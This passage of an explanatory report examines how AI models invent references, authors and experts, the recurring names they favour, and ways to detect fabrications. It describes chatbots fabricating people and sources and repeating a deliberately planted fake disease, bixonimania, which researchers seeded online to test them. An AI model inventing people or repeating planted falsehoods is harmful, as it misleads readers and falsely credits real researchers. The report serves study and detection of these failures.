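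On arXiv, authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher's profile than authors named in real references. This is a relative difference, not the share of authors who are invented. If 90% of authors on real references had a profile, about 70% of those on hallucinated references would. Some authors without a profile may be real people who have published little. Still, the difference suggests that models often invent an author along with a title, so a request for sources can produce people who do not exist even when the user didn't ask about a person.

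The authors who did match a profile were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors on comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a man's name. A similar bias toward famous people appears in other kinds of question. A researcher with a hundred papers on a topic is named alongside its vocabulary far more often than one with two, so the prolific researcher's name is more likely to be generated as an author.

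The combinations of authors are less convincing than the individual names. In many fields the last author is usually the most senior, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in hallucinated references, which also listed fewer authors. Naser similarly found that references that failed the strict test listed 1.81 authors on average, compared with 2.07 for the others. A model may have learned which researchers work on a subject but not which of them work together.

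False references can give researchers credit for work they never did. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. He did not recognize the publication, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Retraction Watch reports that a hallucinated reference listed its cofounder, Ivan Oransky, as the author. CIDRAP describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which auditors checked 30 references and found that 60% were false. Each false reference credited real urologists with work on the paper's narrow topic.

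Google Scholar can turn such an error into a lasting record. As Tay explains, when it finds a reference it cannot match to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it can collect further citations. Such entries are useful for real works that are not online, but they also make invented ones look established. Williamson told The Observer that the paper credited to him had taken on a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026). Invented people can also acquire publication records. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes papers that list recurring made-up names as authors.

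The preference for prominent researchers may extend to valid references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that papers with hallucinated references also cited more productive and more highly cited authors in their valid references than similar papers did. They call the evidence suggestive because nobody knows which valid references came from a model, and inexperienced authors might cite well-known names more often even without AI.

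## The names models give to invented experts

A model asked for "an expert on volcanoes" has to supply a likely name as well as a biography, whereas a user who asks about Dorothea Varnsley has already supplied the name. Millions of names are plausible, but models use a few of them again and again.

### Thirty requests for an expert

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested nine versions of Claude, about ten of GPT and one Gemini model, mostly in March 2026 and at a temperature of 1.0. Thirty prompts asked for a single expert, for example "a fictional researcher who studies marine biology". Another 30 asked for two people who work together, such as co-authors or the directors of a laboratory. Claude and Gemini also received 30 requests for a group of three. All the prompts asked for made-up people, so none of the names is a hallucination.

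Gemini 2.5 Flash named its single expert Aris Thorne in 93% of replies. The most common name from GPT was Elara Voss, who appeared in 23% of replies from the version that used her most. Claude's favorite was Elena Vasquez, often with a colleague called Marcus Chen:

| Claude version | Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Vasquez, when asked for two | Chen, when asked for two | Both, when asked for two |
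|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 replies, so the figures are rough. Sonnet 4's 66% is 20 replies out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 81%. Sonnet 4.6's 6% is 2 out of 30, with an interval of about 2% to 21%. The difference between these two models is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be. The paper's text gives these results as 67% and 7% because it rounds the decimals, while the table cuts them off.

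The decline that Brzozowski and Chung describe as steady was interrupted when the rate for single experts rose from 6% to 30% before falling again. They attribute the decline to active suppression by Anthropic, but any change in the training data could have had the same effect, even if no one set out to remove the name. Another favorite may also have replaced it. They mention that the first name Priya takes Elena's place in later Claude replies, but give no figures.

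Averages over 30 different prompts can also hide how repetitive a model is on any one of them. In *AI Names*, Jochen Voss used the same prompt 100 times for each role. When he asked Claude to name a spaceship pilot in a novel, 31 of the replies were "Kira Voss" and 19 were "Kira Vance". Brzozowski and Chung report that Sonnet 4.5 answered "Marcus Chen" all 100 times when Voss asked for a software developer, but never used that name in their own single-expert test. The profession in the prompt evidently has a strong effect on the name, as a university does on the rest of an invented CV.

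### Whether the names come in pairs

Brzozowski and Chung's main claim is that models produce couples, not just favorite individuals, and that the two names appear together far more often than chance would predict. The table allows a check. Sonnet 4 used Vasquez in 18 of its 30 replies about two experts and Chen in 9. If the two names were independent, the expected number of replies with both would be

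30 × (18/30) × (9/30) = 5.4.

The actual number was 7, a difference small enough to be chance. But across all nine versions, the same calculation predicts about 13 replies with both names, and there were 26. The link is probably real, but it is clearest in versions other than the one with the highest rate.

The prompts may partly explain why the two names appear together. Some asked only for names and others for a scene or a press release, and a prompt that tends to bring out Claude's favorites would make both names more likely. Sonnet 4's replies are better evidence that the names are linked, because it never named a single expert Marcus Chen but used the name in 30% of its replies about two people. It seems to use the name mainly for the second person, and once "Elena Vasquez" is in the text, it can affect the next name.

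Gemini paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of replies. Brzozowski and Chung do not report how often each name appeared separately, and a name as common as Thorne's would appear beside almost any colleague. Elara Voss had no regular partner. In groups of three, Opus 4 added Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to Vasquez and Chen in 20% of replies, while Sonnet 4 never did.

### Where the favorites come from

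The simplest explanation is that the names are common in the training text. Brzozowski and Chung cite a blogger who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions from a public science fiction collection. This frequency could explain the surname, but not why Gemini so often combines it with "Aris". It also does not establish that Gemini learned from that collection.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tested the explanation on story characters. They collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts as plain as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, and more than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse. One of the models was OLMo 3, whose training data is public, so they could count how often it had encountered each name. These are the figures for "Elara":

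| Text | Occurrences per million words |
|---|---|
| 2,700 published novels | 0.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | 1.2 |
| Fiction in OLMo's post-training data | 108 |
| Stories written by OLMo | 6,626 |

Post-training is a better candidate for explaining why models use this name than its popularity in books or on the web, which cannot explain it. The name is far more common in the post-training data, but OLMo uses it about 60 times as often as it appears in the stories there. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found most typical of AI fiction. The share of stories containing one of these words was 3.0% in the example conversations used for fine-tuning and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, so the later stages may have had more influence than their size suggests.

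It is less clear why training would amplify these stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred familiar text, which would push a model toward its safest choices. That may explain why models repeat themselves, but it doesn't explain "Elara" well, since the name is hardly familiar to readers of novels. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and toward harmless lighthouse keepers, but they have not tested this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe the lighthouse pattern as traced end to end, because nobody has retrained OLMo without the 3,053 stories to see whether the name Elias disappears.

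A model can also pick up names from another model's writing. Brzozowski and Chung became interested in the subject because "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing, across five unrelated subject areas, in the output of models fine-tuned on text that Claude had generated. This is good evidence that synthetic training data can pass a name from one model to another, although the fine-tuning data contained a high concentration of Claude's text. It is unclear how Claude acquired the name, or how much such copying affects commercial models. Hamilton and Mimno found that the four models shared most of their typical words but differed in which names they used most often. Elias was the most common in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's.

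Post-training is the best supported of these explanations, at least for characters in stories. Nobody has compared the names of invented experts, such as Elena Vasquez, with training data in the same way.

### What happens when a favorite is banned

Mozo Quesada and colleagues published a larger test in November 2026, with 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They measured repetition without deciding in advance which names to look for. If a collection has N characters and cᵢ of them have name i, the chance that two characters picked at random share a first name is

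SR = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99), or about 3.8%. In the real stories, this chance averaged 7.3% when the researchers did nothing to prevent repetition.

Models given a list of banned names mostly switched to new favorites. The list also cut the share of names found in civil registries by more than half. In a better method, the model wrote the story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names. A program chose among them and penalized any name that had already appeared often, which reduced the average to 0.4%. Turning on reasoning did not change the models' favorites.

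The ban-list result calls for caution about the falling rates for Elena Vasquez, since a newer Claude model may have dropped the name and still be just as repetitive. However, the November test covers only fiction. The newest models in Brzozowski and Chung's test were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which both now have successors, so their exact percentages should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026.

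These tests also differ from everyday use because everyone in them asked for fiction, whereas a student or reporter who wants an expert to quote expects a real one. It is an inference that the same names appear in that case, but a plausible one, because the names also appear in supposedly factual documents.

### Invented authors with real identifiers

Anyone with a free account can upload a document to Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN, the European physics laboratory, and get a genuine DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journals, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They found no record of either in Crossref, a major register of publications. The Zenodo search returned 1,661 results. Six were legitimate papers from a real journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and were attributed to journals that do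 not exist.

These records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023. But DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, adds its own date that the uploader cannot change, and for 99% of the records that date was in March or April 2026. An old publication date is not suspicious in itself, because researchers often upload papers years after publishing them, but in this case there was no journal to publish them.

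Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, followed by Liam Chen with 74. Brzozowski and Chung had chosen the two journals from records they found while looking for names like hers, so her rank is less striking than they suggest, even though they then searched for the journals and not for her name. She also appears on fewer than 5% of the papers, and none of the other leading authors had a name that the models favored in their tests. Eight Italian-sounding names appear on exactly 17 papers each, which looks more like a program rotating through a list than a model choosing names separately for each paper.

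A model could have supplied the name "Elena Vasquez" in response to an honest request for a fictional scientist. The false claim that she published a paper in 2021 came from whoever set up the uploads and filled in the journal and date. The records do not show what that person asked a model to do, so they are evidence of fraud with invented names but not of how often models hallucinate an author. By May 2026 the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 papers, though any service that collects DataCite's records could import them.

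On ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records with names from their list. One profile, under the name Mei-Lin Zhang, listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, none of which had been cited. Its owner had confirmed an email address at a Nigerian university, so the profile may belong to a real person. Brzozowski and Chung accept that some of the names they classify as invented could belong to real researchers.

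One of the 35 papers, dated October 2024, lists both Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors. Sonnet 4, the version that used Vasquez most, came out in May 2025, so the name cannot have come from that model if the paper's date is right. This is a problem for the idea, reported by 404 Media, that such names can be used to identify which model wrote a text. Brzozowski told the site that the method may not stay accurate for long because the names are spreading across the web and into every model's training data.

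Timing is not much help either. ResearchGate pages that combined two of the suspect surnames became much more common from December 2025 and peaked at 62 in April 2026, while pages with comparison surnames such as Ramirez and Liu stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The sizes of these counts are not comparable, because the searches for suspect surnames could return up to three times as many results. The rise is more convincing, but pages with surnames associated with Claude, Gemini and GPT all increased together, which suggests a wave of people producing fake papers rather than the release of any particular model.

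### Invented experts in the news

An AI tool invented experts for a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*. In May 2026, the paper published an article with a section based on the tool's summary of expert quotes from an earlier article. The tool had never received the earlier article, and it made up the results. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs and suspended the journalist.

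In other cases the deception was deliberate. After federal agents killed a nurse, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026, a website claimed that a hospital had fired him for misconduct and quoted the hospital's executive director, "Dr. Elena Vasquez". Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, could not find a hospital in Minnesota with the name the website gave, and Pretti had worked at a different one. Malashenko traces the story to an operation in Vietnam that publishes AI-generated falsehoods. The director's name makes Claude a possible source, but there is no direct evidence of which model wrote the article.

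Another Dr. Vasquez appeared as the founder of Research Gold, a company that sold literature reviews to medical researchers. 404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* reports that she and seven colleagues on its staff page did not exist. The site also listed real specialists who had never agreed to work for it. The names can spread without anyone using a model. Brzozowski and Chung found website templates with sample testimonials from invented customers such as Elena Vasquez, which stay on the published site if its owner forgets to replace them.

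Marketing accounts for many more invented experts. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists over 50 apparently fake experts who had featured more than 1,000 times in the British press. Companies offer these experts' comments to journalists, hoping that news sites will link to the company's site and raise it in search results. One supposed psychiatrist, Barbara Santini, worked for a sex toy shop. In a more recent case, Forbes, Vice and other outlets quoted Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist associated with a seller of painting kits, more than 30 times before Waugh (2026) exposed her in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. AI probably wrote many of these experts' comments, but marketers may have chosen the names.

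The nine names that Brzozowski and Chung tracked do not include Santini or Nicolaou. They include only one of the five invented experts whom a news site attributed to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Sarah Chen. An editor who checked for those nine names would therefore miss most of the invented experts described here, and might reject a real person named Elena Vasquez.

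## What web search and repeated questioning can catch

A list of suspicious names catches few invented experts, but a reader who doubts a biography can also search the web for the person, or ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can check it for signs that the name is unfamiliar. Search works best when no pages about the person exist, and repeated questioning works best when no one answer is much more likely than the others.

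### Searching for the person

If a user has made up Dorothea Varnsley, no web page should describe her, and a model that searches can reply that it found nobody by that name. A failed search is better evidence that she doesn't exist than the model's failure to recall her, because a search can find real people who appear on only one or two pages.

However, searching can make models abstain less. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. The questions most like one about Varnsley had a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" On these, the models abstained 69.6% of the time without search and 60.7% when they could search a copy of Wikipedia. Most of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The average for the other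 eight fell only from about 68% to 64%. Search also raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, so for most of these models the gain in accuracy was larger than the drop in abstention.

Models abstained far more often when the search results indicated that a question had no answer. Xie and colleagues had another model sort the documents found for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to supply an answer and those that indicated there was none. When all the sorted documents indicated there was none, the six models in this comparison abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions. When all the sorted documents seemed to supply an answer, the models abstained on only 16% to 20%. Part of this gap may come from the questions themselves, since some are easier to recognize as unanswerable. Adding ten documents per question that indicated there was no answer raised abstention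 by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked other pages higher.

Invented people are hard to catch with a web search because nobody publishes a page stating that Dorothea Varnsley does not exist. A search is more likely to return pages about people with similar names than clear evidence that she is invented. Telling a model that it can abstain if a question has no answer may help. When Xie and colleagues did this, abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points.

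In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) repeatedly asked two Gemini 2.5 models to recommend physicists, with and without web search, in December 2025 and January 2026. They then looked for the names in the American Physical Society's publication records. The share of names that matched a real author was already high without search and changed little with it. When asked for researchers similar to a fictional or non-academic figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more often with search, but the smaller Flash model did not. The study tested lists of names, so its results do not show whether search would make the details of a biography more accurate.

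Links in a reply don't prove that its claims are true. *PaperAsk* (2025) cites a study of medical answers in which 50–90% were not fully supported by their sources, and the problem persisted when GPT-4o could search the web.

### Pages about somebody else

A search for a name returns pages about everyone who shares it. If a user asks about an invented historian called Sarah Chen, a model could combine the careers of several real Sarah Chens. A web page would then support every detail, even though no single person had that career.

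To avoid such mixtures, a program can sort the pages before it extracts anything. In *Scholar Name Disambiguation with Search-enhanced LLM Across Language* (2024), a model checks whether a page gives biographical details, such as education and employment, and then whether it is about the right scholar. Even a match on name and employer can be wrong, because a large institution may have several scholars with the same name. *mimeo* (2026), a program that builds profiles of experts from public material, checks for namesakes before its main search. It runs one web search and uses a model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user can choose between, say, an economist and a basketball coach.

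A model cannot tell two people with the same name apart from the name alone. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on people from the history of the Mongol world, including five cases in which two different people had identical names. Given only the names, every model got all five wrong. When the models also received evidence from historical sources, one got four right and abstained on the fifth.

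More evidence can also mislead. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged whether the names in 372 pairs of similar author names referred to the same person, and they gave the same verdict on only 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident that seven pairs were matches, and a manual review confirmed six. The other pair was two researchers named Kim, with different given names, who shared co-authors. The same clue can evidently mislead two models, so agreement from a second model is weaker confirmation than it seems.

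A single poor page can lead a model to identify the wrong person. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to identify someone from clues that included a degree in economics and a dream of living in America. One search result was a snippet from a crossword site that mentioned the surname of someone South Sudanese. The agent then searched for a South Sudanese economist and settled on a real one. This kind of mistake is a particular risk with obscure people, because there may be no better page to correct it.

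A search can also miss real people who are obscure. A historian who has published one chapter may have no page that a search engine ranks highly, or only pages in another language. If a search finds nothing, a model can accurately reply that it found no historian of that name, but it cannot conclude that no such historian exists.

### A planted disease with an invented author

An invented person or thing can also have its own web pages. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The preprints' lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, an invented researcher at Asteria Horizon University, which was also invented. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made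 up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to include a university because universities rank highly as sources of information.

Anyone who read the preprints could have discovered the hoax. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", the acknowledgments thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text states that the entire paper is made up. Even so, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the disease, bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out conditions such as conjunctivitis and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of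 a screen.

Copilot's description could have been a guess, since a model can call any unfamiliar disease rare. Gemini's is harder to explain as a guess because the word "bixonimania" doesn't suggest blue light, although some of the questions had mentioned it. At least some of the April replies probably came from live searches, since the first blog post went up in March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, and new text usually takes longer than a few weeks to reach a chatbot through training. Osmanovic Thunström, however, emphasizes training data as the way the disease reached the chatbots.

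Human researchers repeated the claim too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. The journal withdrew the article in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, according to its notice, *Retraction* (2026). The notice adds that the authors disagree with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, but she offers no measurements to support this.

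Repeating a planted falsehood and inventing a life for Varnsley both count as hallucinations, but the planted claims about bixonimania have a source. Several chatbots may give matching accounts of it because they have drawn on the same pages, and a quick search will seem to confirm them. An account of Varnsley has no source, so it is more likely to change from one conversation to the next, and a search should find nothing to support it. The best way to expose a planted falsehood is to read its source, which for bixonimania openly admitted the hoax.

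The experiment tested whether chatbots would repeat claims about a disease, not a biography of Izgubljenovic. But there are already pages about invented experts such as Elena Vasquez. Tay warns that the entries Google Scholar creates from false references can also mislead assistants that search the web.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated questioning requires no outside source. The user asks the same question in several new conversations and compares the answers. The conversations have to be new because models tend to repeat answers that are already in the text. Suppose that five conversations about Varnsley produce these details:

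| Conversation | Nationality | Doctorate | First book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | British | Oxford | 1998 |
| 2 | British | Cambridge | 2003 |
| 3 | British | Oxford | 1995 |
| 4 | British | Edinburgh | 2001 |
| 5 | British | Leeds | 2007 |

Five answers make ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on her nationality, one agrees on her university, and none agrees on the year of her first book. The university and the year are evidently guesses. The nationality is also a guess, but her name makes "British" the likely answer every time, so comparing answers doesn't catch it. Years and titles are better details to compare because they have many plausible values.

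Repeated questioning is less likely to expose a false answer when the model assigns that answer a high probability. A false answer with a probability of 0.3 would appear in all five conversations about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If its probability were 0.9, it would appear in all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At the lowest temperature setting, the model would normally give the same answer every time, so agreement would not be evidence that the answer is true.

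Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used repeated questioning to detect false references. They asked each model for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched for the exact titles with Bing. By this test, GPT-4 had made up 46.8% of its titles and the ChatGPT model of the time 59.6%. The researchers then asked the same model in three separate sessions who had written each work, and measured how much the author lists overlapped. They compared the method to detectives interviewing witnesses separately and asking open questions.

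For GPT-4, the overlap score separated real titles from false ones with an AUROC of 0.878. Asking ten times whether the work existed did about as well (0.887). For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, asking about authors worked better than any single wording of the direct question about whether the work existed. Combining the two approaches worked best for every model, but no version worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model. All these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

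The method failed when a false title strongly suggested particular authors. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", and in all three sessions it attributed the book to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented expert with a name the model often generates, such as Gemini's Aris Thorne, could pass the check in the same way.

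Real works and people can fail the test too. A model may recognize a real paper but not know who wrote it, so its answers change and the paper looks invented. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, a real researcher and one of Agrawal's co-authors. Inconsistent answers show that the model does not know a detail, but not whether the person exists.

A user could instead ask a different model to find the errors. Monperrus gave five models a list of the false claims he had already found in biographies of him and asked which ones appeared in each text. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of them, and nearly 99% of the errors it reported were correct. GPT-4o mini found only 34%, and about three quarters of its reports were wrong. But the models only had to match each text against the list, so this method cannot detect new inventions, and nobody has such a list for a stranger.

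### Reading signals inside the model

A detector that reads a model's internal activity could flag an unfamiliar name before the reply begins. Brzezinka's measures separated famous Polish athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but were much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones.

These results apply to names, not to the individual claims in a biography. A generated biography of a real person usually mixes true and false details, and recognizing the name does not show which details are true.

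Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms if most of the names it checked were real. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 names are invented, and the detector flags 90% of the invented names and 10% of the real ones. It would flag 45 invented names and 95 real ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

Such detectors are also of little use to most readers, because running one requires access to the activity inside the model. Users of a commercial chatbot do not have that access, so the developer would have to build and run the detectors. A detector may also fail on new subjects, as Vaddi and Vaddi's did.

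### Checking a suspicious biography

A reader with a doubtful biography of Dorothea Varnsley does not need any of this equipment and can check it in three steps.

1. Find out whether she exists. Search for her full name together with her field, and open the pages instead of relying on the snippets. Look for at least two pages that do not copy from each other. When asking a chatbot, start with "Does she exist?" and not "Where did she study?", because Jung and Gonen found that models often recognize a made-up thing when asked directly but still answer other questions about it.
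2. Check the identifiers. Open the DOI of each publication and compare the title and authors with those in the biography. A working link is not enough. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of published biomedical papers flagged thousands of suspected false references with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers.
3. Look at institutional pages. Find the university's own website without using a link from the biography, and look for her among the staff or in the library's catalog of doctoral theses. Make sure that the university itself exists, since a search for Asteria Horizon University would have exposed Izgubljenovic. If Varnsley does not appear, contact the department, because staff pages can be out of date.
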